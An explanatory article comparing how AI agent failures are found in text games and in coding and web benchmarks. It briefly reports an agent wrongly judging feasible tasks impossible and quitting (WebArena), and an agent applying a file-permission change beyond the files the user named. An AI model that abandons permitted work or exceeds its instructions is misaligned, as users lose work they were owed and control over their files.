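# Do AI Agent Failures Seen in Games Carry Over to Software Engineering and Web Browsing?

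## The question and the environments being compared

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, reading the result of each action before it chooses the next. Companies now use agents to repair software and operate websites, but much of what researchers know about how agents fail comes from puzzles, text adventures and simulated households. These are structured environments, with fixed rules, a limited set of actions and a state that an evaluator can read exactly. Software repair and web browsing are open-ended tasks, with many possible actions, many acceptable solutions and only partial ways of checking success. Failures seen in structured environments may not carry over to open-ended tasks, and few studies have compared the two directly.

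One simple failure is repeating an action that had no effect. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, an agent might try to pick up an object under the wrong name, and the game prints "Nothing happens". Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues observed in *ALFWorld* (2020) that this message contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most likely next action tends to issue the same command again.

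In a code repository, the repeated action may be an edit. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent repairing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. At steps 9 and 10, the agent repeated an edit that had already failed. Then it reread the file, edited a different block and went on to fix the bug.

A web agent might keep clicking a button that is no longer on the page. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 repeated invalid actions on its test websites. The software stopped a run if the agent took the same action more than three times on the same observation, or issued three invalid actions in a row. All of these cases could be labeled loops, but the Django run ended in success and a rule cut the web runs short, so a count of loops would mean something different in each environment.

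### How an agent works and where its failures come from

In each cycle of the agent loop, the model receives an observation, such as a room description, the output of a command or the content of a web page. It writes some reasoning and an action, software carries out the action, and the result becomes the next observation. In Zhou and colleagues' formal description, the agent picks an action *a*ₜ at step *t* based on the instruction, the current observation *o*ₜ and the earlier actions and observations. A transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* then turns the current state and the action into a new state. The agent sees the observation but never the full state, so it can be wrong about where it is. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced the HORIZON benchmark and studied failed runs in four domains. They add that errors can enter at any stage of the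 loop and compound over later cycles.

The harness is the software around the model. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of command-line agents by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), explains that the harness supplies the tools, memory, instructions and step limit, and formats what the model reads. Testing an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states.

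In WebArena, for example, the instructions told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly judged 54.9% of the feasible tasks to be impossible. When Zhou and colleagues deleted that instruction, GPT-4's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. The problem came mainly from one line of the prompt, but someone reading only the failed runs might have blamed the model for giving up too early, or the difficulty of the web.

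A trajectory is the full record of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt, along with the outcome. The outcome may differ from what the agent reports. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Researchers who study failures read trajectories and label the recurring mistakes, or failure modes, often with a defined set of labels called an error taxonomy.

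Such a label can name a symptom or a root cause, and the two are easy to mix up. Repetition, for example, is a symptom. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports repeated searches in all three repair agents it covers. Some followed a failed search, while in others the agent had already found something and did not act on it. A better search tool might help after a failed search, but it would probably do nothing for an agent that doesn't act on what it finds.

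The HORIZON researchers allow one trajectory to carry several labels for much the same reason. An agent may make a bad plan because it has forgotten a constraint, and in that case they would give it an explicit way to track constraints instead of more examples of planning. This makes it hard to tell whether a failure carries over, because the same symptom may appear in every environment while its causes vary between them.

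### The environments that recur

ALFWorld turns household tasks from an older visual benchmark, ALFRED, into text. Its six task types include putting an object away, heating or cleaning an object before putting it away, and examining an object under a light. The agent sees only its current surroundings and the effect of its last action, so it has to search for things.

ScienceWorld (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a larger text world built around 30 tasks from elementary science, such as testing whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It has ten connected locations and 25 kinds of action. At each step there are about 200,000 combinations of action and object, most of them meaningless. Some processes run without the agent, such as hot objects warming their surroundings and plants dying without water.

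WebShop is a simulated shop, not the open web, which matters when a paper reports results on "web" tasks. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) stocked it with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and collected 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent can search or press a button, and pressing "Buy" ends the episode. The same search always returns the same results.

WebArena comes closer to ordinary browsing. Its 812 tasks run on four kinds of working website (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a management system for an online store), with extras such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The researchers host the sites and can restore them to their starting state.

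For software, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) collects 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the issue text and a codebase averaging 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch that passes the relevant tests. Many later studies use a subset, SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this subset rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, according to Anthropic, so failure lists compiled from older models can go out of date quickly.

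DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has longer tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, it contains 113 tasks across 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages, and the tasks were written from scratch to reduce the chance that they appeared in models' training data. Hand-written tests check what the finished program does, regardless of how the code is written, and the agents work without internet access.

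### How games, repositories and live websites differ

None of these six environments is a live website. Zhou and colleagues hosted WebArena's sites themselves, which avoided CAPTCHAs, unpredictable content changes and changes in site configuration, all of which an agent on the open web has to handle. WebArena therefore falls between the columns below, because its pages resemble live ones but it can be reset like a game.

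| Property | Games and simulated worlds | Code repositories | Live websites | Failure it makes possible or hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | A limited set of commands | Almost any edit or shell command | Clicks, typing and navigation across many sites | A small set hides destructive actions that a shell allows |
| Visibility of the state | Partial for the agent, complete for the evaluator | Files are open to inspection, but there are too many to read | The page is visible, the site's database is not | Partial views make false beliefs possible; without the true state, an evaluator may miss them |
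| Speed and clarity of feedback | Immediate, sometimes uninformative | Detailed error messages; tests can be slow | Pages load late and may not confirm an action | Vague feedback invites repetition; late feedback invites action on the wrong page |
| Reversibility | A restart restores everything | Version control restores tracked files, but not every side effect | Purchases and messages may be final | Easy resets hide the cost of a harmful action |
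| Change from outside | None, or change by fixed rules | Little in a sealed test; more in a shared project | Content, layout and access can change at any time | A stable world hides the failure to notice change |
| Number of valid solutions | From one to several | Usually many | Usually many | Many routes make a detour look like a mistake, or a mistake look like a detour |
| How success is checked | A program reads the final state | Tests cover part of the behaviour | Often only visible page content or human judgment | Incomplete checks hide failures that look like successes |

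The range of actions matters most for harm. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes an ALFWorld prompt with ten commands, such as "open", "heat" and "look", none of which can do much damage. A shell lets an agent do more damage. In an operating-system case from HORIZON, the user asked for a change of file permissions that excluded the user's own files, and the agent applied the change to everything. An ALFWorld agent might misread an instruction just as badly, but it would only leave an object, such as a mug, in the wrong place.

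Investigators have to interpret a repeated action in light of the feedback the agent received. According to Bin and colleagues, a terminal returns exit codes, stack traces, logs and the differences between file versions. An agent that repeats a failing command there has often failed to use an available explanation, whereas the ALFWorld agent had none to use. On web pages, timing can also cause errors. In another HORIZON case, a page loaded slowly behind a pop-up banner, and the agent mistook the profile still on screen for the one it was trying to open, so it took its next actions on the wrong profile.

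It would be too simple to say that games have one right answer and real tasks have many. ScienceWorld gives credit for melting ice whether the agent uses a stove, builds a campfire or leaves the ice on the counter. In WebShop several products can earn full marks, since the reward depends on how well the purchase fits the request:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

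A request with two attributes, one option and a price limit has four scored requirements, so a product of the right type that misses only the option scores 3/4. The evaluator can identify exactly which requirement the agent missed.

Repositories rarely allow that kind of precision. Each SWE-bench task has at least one test that fails before the reference fix and passes after it, and a median of 51 further tests check that older functions still work. These tests are a fairly strong check, but a wrong patch can still pass if they are incomplete. The run is then recorded as a success, so anyone who looks for failure modes only among failed runs will miss it. Far fewer failures should be missed this way in a game where a program can read directly from the game state whether the goal was reached.

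### Four meanings of "carry over"

A claim that failures carry over from games can mean several things, and each needs its own test. Label transfer means that annotators can reliably apply the same failure-mode labels in a new environment. Frequency transfer means that those failure modes occur there in similar proportions. Detector transfer means that a failure predictor fitted in one environment still separates failed from successful runs in another. Repair transfer means that a correction or lesson learned from failures in one environment reduces failures in another.

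The label "repeated action" fits failures in a simulated house, a code repository and a web page reasonably well, but the frequency of these failures varies widely, even within software. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that agents got stuck in a loop of edits and errors in under 4% of failures for the models it tested, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4 in the original study of SWE-agent, a harness for software repair. Both the models and the tasks differ between the two studies, so the figures don't show how much either contributed to the difference.

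A detector built from game trajectories might raise an alarm whenever the agent keeps returning to the same kind of action. This signal has some value in software. Among 500 coding runs in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), the 123 failed runs passed through the edit loop 8.4 times on average, compared with 5.1 times for the successful runs. But successful runs also repeat the loop because programmers normally edit code, run it and edit it again, so a threshold that suits a game could flag many healthy runs.

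Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, tried this in practice with more sophisticated predictors. When they moved the predictors between ALFWorld and DeepSWE and kept the same models, the predictors' ability to rank failed runs above successful ones fell to roughly chance. The researchers used only checks available in both environments, so missing inputs do not explain the drop. The same check can predict success differently in the two environments.

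The right repair for a failure depends on its cause. To stop the repetition in ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues had their agent generate alternative commands after a failed one, which makes sense when the wording or the object's name was wrong. Rephrasing an edit would not help a coding agent that misremembers the contents of a file. It needs to reread the file, as the Django agent did. Still, the four kinds of transfer are not a sequence in which each depends on the one before. A rule such as "after a failure, look again before acting" might help in both a game and a repository even if loops are common in one and rare in the other.

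Whether scores correlate across environments is a separate question from all of these. For example, three models might solve 90%, 70% and 50% of the tasks in a game, and 60%, 40% and 20% of those in a set of repositories. These scores are perfectly correlated, so a developer choosing between the models could test them on the game instead of the repositories. Yet the models might fail in the game only by getting stuck in loops, and in the repositories only by patching the wrong file. Two environments could also produce the same mix of failures but rank the models in a different order.

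## Identifying failures in games and simulated worlds

Before researchers can compare failures between environments, they have to decide which actions count as failures. Games make this easier because an evaluator can replay the agent's commands and look up the true state at each step, including where every object is. For example, a script can detect that the agent lost track of a hammer by checking whether it tried to use the hammer while the hammer was in another room.

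*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to text adventures, in which the player reads a description and types short commands. The suite has 122 tasks: 10 from TextWorld, 16 from a faster version called TextWorldExpress, 12 from ALFWorld, 30 from ScienceWorld and 54 from Jericho, a collection of adventures written by and for people. The agent gets a short general prompt and up to 100 steps per game. The researchers tested 76 model configurations, nearly all five times per task, and released 47,022 logs.

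The TALES prompt does not list the valid commands, which affects which failures can occur. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 18% in TextWorld with this prompt and 39% with one that listed every valid action. An agent that picks from such a list can rarely name an object that isn't there, so a low count of that failure may be due to the harness.

### The two TALES detectors

Cui and colleagues name three abilities an agent needs: rule learning (working out from feedback what the environment allows), situated awareness (keeping an accurate picture of the current state) and strategic action (choosing steps that make progress with limited resources). They built automatic detectors for failures in rule learning and situated awareness.

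The rule-learning detector looks for an agent that repeats an identical command in a state where that command has just failed. It goes through each log twice:

1. The first pass looks for error messages. If the game rejects a command and the agent keeps sending it while the errors continue, the detector records a failure.
2. The second pass looks for loops. If the agent has settled into repeating the same commands word for word despite repeated feedback, the detector records a failure.

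To limit false alarms, the detector flags repetition only when it continues over several cycles with exactly the same wording. An agent that changes its wording slightly may be looking for a phrase the game accepts, so the detector does not flag these variations.

The situated-awareness detector looks for commands that refer to something out of the agent's reach. It replays the log and extracts the agent's location and inventory, the location of each object and the rooms visited so far. It then sorts each failure into one of three groups:

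- **Hallucination:** the object exists nowhere in the game, and no earlier message mentioned it.
- **Stale reference:** an earlier message mentioned the object, but it no longer exists.
- **Scope violation:** the object is in a room the agent visited earlier, but the agent has left that room and is not carrying it.

In a short invented game that illustrates these rules, the agent has to light a lantern locked in a kitchen cupboard. It starts in a shed with a single match and a hammer that can break the lock. The game has no key, and the agent never visits the attic, which contains a rope.

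| Step | Command | Reply | True state | Detector result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strike match | The match burns away. | The match no longer exists | None |
| 2 | go to kitchen | You enter the kitchen. | The agent is in the kitchen | None |
| 3 | open cupboard | It is locked. | The cupboard is locked | None, as this is the first attempt |
| 4–7 | open cupboard (four times) | It is locked. | Unchanged | Rule-learning failure |
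| 8 | force cupboard | I don't understand. | Unchanged | None, as the wording is new |
| 9 | unlock cupboard with key | You see no key. | The game has no key | Hallucination |
| 10 | take match | You see no match. | The match burned at step 1 | Stale reference |
| 11 | hit cupboard with hammer | You see no hammer. | The hammer is in the shed | Scope violation |
| 12 | take rope | You see no rope. | The rope is in the unvisited attic | None |

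The detectors apply their definitions correctly here, but the results are a poor guide to how well the agent played. Neither detector flags the agent's worst mistake, burning the only match at step 1, which made the game impossible to win. Step 11 counts as a failure even though the agent had finally found the right way to open the cupboard and had only forgotten to bring the hammer. The rope at step 12 fits none of the three groups because it exists, but in a room the agent has never entered.

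### Failure counts by model and game

The ten highest-scoring configurations averaged between 4.4 and 9.5 detected failures per game, compared with a median of 32 across all configurations. These figures are the sum of the two detectors' counts.

| Model | TALES score (out of 100) | Detected failures per game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (one run per task) | 64.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 5.9 |
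| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with limited reasoning | 52.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.4 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.1 | 132.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.7 | 152.9 |

Some averages exceed 100 even though no run lasted more than 100 steps, so one command can evidently count more than once. The figures are therefore not percentages of actions that failed.

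Models with lower scores generally had more failures, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly), but there were large exceptions. Gemma 4 31B had almost seven times as many failures as Llama 3.1 405B, although their scores were similar. Llama 4 Maverick had about as few failures as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scored less than a third as much, so an agent can play badly without setting off either detector.

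On Jericho alone, the same top ten averaged 7.7 to 11.6 failures per game. Jericho's games are harder, but also longer. Their reference solutions average 87 steps, compared with 6 in ALFWorld, so a Jericho agent has many more chances to fail. Cui and colleagues also compared strong models with and without extended reasoning on Jericho. The games rejected 6.9% of commands from the reasoning models and 9.7% from the others, but about half of the runs in both groups contained repeated cycles of actions.

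The newest models still make these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 failures in the first 100 steps of each Jericho game, only slightly fewer than the best older model, though it earned 66.9% of the available points within 500 steps. According to Cui and colleagues, earlier models often started a memorized solution and got stuck in a loop after a death or an unexpected event, while GPT-6 Astra recovered. Its output also showed prior knowledge of some games. On the first step of *Zork I*, its reasoning summary included "I know the classic walkthrough". Failure counts in famous games therefore partly reflect recall of those games.

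Rule-learning failures also seem to hold agents back more than situated-awareness failures do. Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps instead of 100. Models with more rule-learning failures in the other games gained less from the extra steps in Jericho (a rank correlation of −0.82), while the link was much weaker for situated-awareness failures (−0.39). Seven models are too few to settle this, but one explanation is that a loop can use up all the remaining steps, while a reference to a missing object may waste only one.

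### Why poor strategy has no detector

Cui and colleagues did not build a detector for failures of strategic action. Defining such a failure as a step that uses up resources without bringing the agent closer to its goal would also include the early steps an agent needs to learn how an unfamiliar world works. Whether such a step is wasteful depends on what the agent already knows, which depends partly on its training data, and the researchers had no direct way to inspect that knowledge.

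They did label reasoning failures by hand in 28 logs, but this takes a lot of judgment. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was playing a ScienceWorld game in which it had to find some lead and freeze it. When it opened the kitchen freezer, the researchers labeled this a failure of deduction because a freezer is an unlikely place to find lead. But the agent also had a good reason to look at the freezer, since it had to freeze the lead.

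### What agents know and what they do

A failed action does not show whether the agent misunderstood its situation or understood it and chose badly. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) developed Task2Quiz, a test that measures an agent's knowledge of a world separately from its success there. They generated 30 TextWorld environments with 3 to 20 rooms each, and added locks and useless objects to make them harder.

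The agent first works through a set of tasks, 224 in total across the environments. To lead the agent past as many rooms and objects as possible, a program builds the set by repeatedly adding the task that covers the most of those still missing. The agent then takes a quiz on what it has seen. The 1,967 questions come from the game's facts, such as where the apple is, which key fits a lock or whether a box is locked. The program also checks whether the agent had a chance to learn each answer. If the agent never entered the kitchen, for example, a question about an apple there counts as unanswerable for that run.

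GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of the tasks and answered 50.23% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks (34.38%) but answered 58.55% of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its environment.

However, part of Qwen's lead could come from recognizing what it had not seen. The quiz score includes the unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is apparently that the agent cannot know, and an agent that explores less will face more of them. Comparing results within a single model avoids some of this problem. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy environments and far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz score stayed fairly stable. GPT-5.1 scored much higher on object locations (62.52%) than on hidden properties (35.93%), such as whether a box is locked, which an agent can learn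 only by trying to open it.

An earlier study, *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), described a "knowing-doing gap" in the models of the time. The researchers asked the models five questions about NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, and compared the answers with how the models played. GPT-4o answered correctly that rotten food can kill the player and that taking the stairs up from the first level ends the game, but when it played, it ate rotten food and took those stairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro also left the dungeon, but it had answered the question about the stairs incorrectly, so its mistake may have come from a lack of knowledge.

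A quiz about general rules doesn't show whether the agent noticed that they applied. GPT-4o may have known that rotten food is dangerous without realizing that the food it was eating was rotten. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) addressed this by asking each model about the same state in which it had to act. They used 19,663 states, mostly from ALFWorld, TextWorld and a grid world called BabyAI-Text. For each state, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had worked and what the agent was carrying. They tested 17 fast systems that choose from a list of options without writing out reasoning, along with a reasoning model, GPT-6.1.

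For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This is limited evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, because a system that usually gets the facts right has few other states in which to make errors. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94.3% of states, so about 94% of its errors would have occurred in those states even if knowing the facts made no difference. The actual figure was 85%. It chose a correct action 89.5% of the time when it had all the facts right and 70.1% of the time when it got at least one wrong, so knowing the facts did help.

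The questions may also leave out something the decision depends on. Suppose two states give the same answers to every question, but the agent should go north in one and south in the other. Correct answers then can't tell it which way to go. Li and colleagues therefore say that a set of questions can support a diagnosis only if, among all the states *s* that share the same answers, at least one action is correct everywhere:

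⋂ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, where *G*(*s*) is the set of correct actions in state *s*

Some generated states meet this condition. Models that could read every fact, and could choose perfectly when given the facts, still lost 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both from the record of the run. This is better evidence of a gap, since the models had everything they needed. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the systems often lacked a plan. Telling one of the fast systems its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it facts added at most 5.

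Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for the gap inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, cross a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. From its internal activations they estimated which state it believed it was in, and from its choices they inferred how much it valued each state. They then defined the gap as the value the model gave up by not taking the best action according to its own beliefs:

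gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterward. The model's position became harder to read from its activations as it reasoned, so the improvement did not come from a more precise representation of its position. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into it anyway.

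### Wrong theories in ARC-AGI-3

Some failures concern an agent's theory of how the world works, and these are difficult to define exactly even in a game. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, covers 160 replays. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand. It reports three common failures:

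- **A true local effect but a false world model.** The model sees what an action does without working out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned how to rotate a container and how to dip it in paint, but never combined the two to copy the target pattern. This was the most common failure.
- **The wrong analogy from training data.** The model mistakes the game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wastes actions testing rules that don't apply.
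- **Solving a level without learning the game.** Opus 4.7 finished one level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from the mistaken theory.

The game state alone would not reveal the last of these, because it shows only a quick win. ARC Prize needed the model's written reasoning to find the mistake. For GPT-5.5, that reasoning came from separate runs with a setup that prompted the model to explain itself, so it may have behaved differently in the scored runs.

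These categories describe older models. By September, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all of the games in one of the foundation's two main harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept compact notes on the rules, the positions of objects and its unfinished plans.

An agent can also succeed after adopting a wrong theory. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined 119 successful runs by language models on ARC-AGI-3. The models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how the games worked and later corrected 451 of them (76%). Human players corrected 11 of 15. Counting every false belief as a failure would therefore record many failures in successful runs.

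### When a repeated action is a useful test

The same problem arises even when an agent just repeats a command. In one of the TALES logs, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed "pray" in *Zork I*, and the game replied, "If you pray enough, your prayers may be answered." The agent went on praying for 36 steps. Cui and colleagues reasonably labeled this a failure, but the reply does suggest that praying again might work. It made sense to try a second time but not a 36th, even though the command and the reply were the same each time. An evaluator who knows the exact state of the game still has to judge how many attempts were reasonable.

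Two other studies try to measure whether exploration is useful. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a crafting game, without assigning them a task. It measured the share of important places, objects and states they found, then tested whether this information helped another agent complete tasks. Shallow or repetitive exploration could make that agent perform worse.

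*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) instead divides the number of different states an agent visited that lie on at least one successful path by the total number of different states it visited. An agent that visited 40 states, 10 of them on a successful path, would score 0.25. Both measures describe exploration as a whole, so neither shows whether a particular step was a mistake. Visiting an empty room that is not on any successful path lowers the ratio, even if the agent had to look inside to learn that it was empty.

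## Identifying failures in software engineering and web browsing

Unlike text games, repositories and live websites don't give evaluators a complete record of the true state. Failing tests show that a patch is wrong but not where the agent made its mistake, so researchers have to look for the mistake in the trajectories. Some use a language model to read them, some rely on people, and some apply simple rules to the list of actions. The method they use affects which failures they find.

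### Labeling failed patches in SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, built a harder benchmark on the model of SWE-bench, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The average reference solution changes 107 lines across about four files. They labeled failed runs on the 731 public tasks in three steps:

1. They looked at a random sample of trajectories and wrote a set of failure categories by hand.
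2. For each model, a script selected the runs that had not solved the task and kept the last 20 turns of each.
3. GPT-5 read those turns along with strict descriptions of the categories, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and chose one category per run.

The researchers chose 20 turns because the labels matched human judgments better than those based on 10 or 40. To justify using a model as the judge, they cite the original SWE-agent study, in which automated labels agreed with human ones 87% of the time. That study used an earlier judge on an earlier benchmark, so the figure supports the general method more than these particular labels.

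The table breaks down the failures of six models, using versions from September 2025. A "wrong solution" is valid code that doesn't fix the problem. "Context overflow" means the record of the run grew too long for the model to handle. In a typical loop, the agent keeps searching and rereading files without starting on the change.

| Model | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Wrong file | Tool use | Context overflow | Loop | Other |
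|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 23% | 4% | 18% | 7% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 11% | 8% | 2% | 70% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 32% | 19% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 26% | 8% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 23% | 9% | 42% | 1% | 10% | 3% |

These percentages combine the published counts for runs that submitted a patch and runs that didn't. The counts are not entirely consistent (they add up to 789 failures for GPT-4o, more than the number of tasks), so small differences in the table mean little.

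The large differences between models are still hard to dismiss. Opus 4.1 submitted a patch in 74% of its failed runs, and about half of those patches were wrong solutions. GPT-5 submitted one in only 27% of its failed runs, and the judge attributed most of the rest to tool misuse. Sonnet 4 failed mainly by running out of context or getting stuck in loops. The models worked on the same tasks in the same harness, so software engineering has no single failure profile to compare with one from games.

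The budget also affected the results. For this analysis, Deng and colleagues stopped each run after 50 turns or $2 of model use. Under these limits, Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 25.9%. They solved 42.7% and 41.8% in the main results, where the stated settings include the turn limit but no cost limit. Some of the labeled failures may therefore be runs that would have succeeded with a larger budget. The "other" category includes runs that exceeded a cost limit because the model worked inefficiently, which may explain why the category is so large for Sonnet 4.

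A judge that reads only the last 20 turns may also miss the cause of a failure. In a 50-turn run, the judge starts reading at turn 31. If the agent made a wrong assumption at turn 5, the judge sees only the consequences, such as a patch to the wrong function.

### When coding runs go wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined where each failure began. It used Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks such as creating a shared directory with the right permissions. A run passes only if the final state satisfies the tests. The runs came from seven models in three harnesses. The researchers kept 89 tasks that covered all 21 model-harness combinations, which gave them 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones.

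Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run and quoted the evidence for them. Two people then independently reviewed the whole trajectory and decided every label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but seeing the same draft labels may have made their answers more similar.

In each failed run they marked three points:

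- **The decisive error** is the mistake that determined the eventual failure. It may not be the first mistake in the run.
- **Lock-in** is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- **The first observable sign** is the first evidence in the run that something has gone wrong.

The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first observable sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so many agents spent more than half of a run on work that could no longer succeed. In at least half of the runs, agents had at most one step to correct the decisive error before lock-in, but 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

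In one case, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing git repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong directory, where it wrote every page of the site. The first error message appeared at step 23, when git reported that the directory was not a repository. A judge that started reading near the end of this run would see the git error but miss its cause, which occurred 21 steps earlier.

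Zhao and colleagues apply the label "unrecoverable" in hindsight, and they say it means only that they saw no recovery, not that recovery was impossible. The GPT-5 agent could presumably have moved its pages into the repository at step 23 if it had understood the message. To find when recovery actually became impossible, researchers would have to restart the run from several saved states and see whether any agent could still finish.

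### False premises and ignored warnings

The annotators also assigned a root cause to each decisive error. The most common was a false premise (30.7%), where the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment. The agent lacked knowledge of the subject or a tool in 24.0% of errors and neglected a stated requirement in 14.9%. No other cause exceeded 9%.

One agent needed to create a directory at /srv/shared. It began its command with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". The error meant only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the directory somewhere else, with the right access rules. Its second command had already created /srv/shared. The shell would not have reached the part of that command containing "sudo" if the first part had failed.

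SWE-Bench Pro has no category for false premises. A coding agent that misunderstood how a function worked would probably be labeled "wrong solution", as would an agent that understood the function but wrote a bad fix. SWE-Bench Pro's categories mostly describe the form a failure took at the end, while the other study's categories describe what caused it.

Zhao and colleagues group false premises with neglected requirements, misread output, ignored warnings and actions taken without basic checks. They say the agent had access to the information it needed in all of these cases. This group was the largest source of decisive errors for every combination of model and harness, but its share ranged from 44% to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the same tasks, it was 57% in the OpenHands harness and 80% in Terminus2. Someone comparing a game with a repository could easily mistake a harness difference of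 that size for an effect of the environment.

Ignored feedback was the root cause of only 4.1% of decisive errors, but it was common in failed runs. Observable error signals appeared about equally often in failed runs (72%) and successful ones (74%). Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful cases and 37% of the failed ones. Many agents evidently went wrong for some other reason and then missed the chance to notice their mistake.

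Repetition was also more often a consequence than a cause. After lock-in, 15% of the failed runs mainly repeated the same approach. Another 24% mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and those runs accounted for 39% of all steps after lock-in. Because the agent keeps trying different repairs, a detector that looks for repeated commands would miss most of this activity.

Telling the agent about its mistake doesn't always help. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that watches coding agents and sends them corrections. In a sample of runs that did not recover, the agent ignored the correction in 37% and stopped the task too early in 22%. The editor or another tool broke down in 19%.

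Errors are also common in successful runs. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, and the median recovery in these runs took five steps. Successful ARC-AGI-3 players had also often believed something false along the way. A list of mistakes therefore can't distinguish failed runs from successful ones unless it also includes what the agent did after each one.

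Another experiment shows that an evaluator catches more locked-in runs when it knows the task's requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run, without knowing the outcome, and judged whether the run had already locked in. It caught 18.2% of the locked-in runs when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the core requirements. For runs in which the agent had neglected a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. The visible state was the same in both tests, but the evaluator had a better idea of what the agent was supposed to do. Game researchers can usually take that knowledge for granted.

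### Two samples from the same web benchmark

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, such as finding a product that meets several conditions. Two studies each sorted 100 runs on this benchmark and got very different results. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small web agents on live sites and inspected their failures by hand. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained its agents on recorded runs from about 200,000 websites and sorted the benchmark runs with a rule.

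| | Yang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the sample | 100 failed runs from several versions of the agent | 100 runs with any outcome from one agent |
| Method | People chose a cause | A priority rule chose one outcome, mostly from the pattern of actions |
| What the agent received | A screenshot and a text message about the effect of each action | A screenshot and a list of its earlier actions |
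| Access problems | 51% | 9% |
| Other results | Reasoning and knowledge 27%, clicking or reading the page wrongly 13%, unclear task or faulty judge 9% | Click loop 29%, going back repeatedly 22%, ending in repeated scrolling 20%, completed 11%, step limit 8%, no action 1% |

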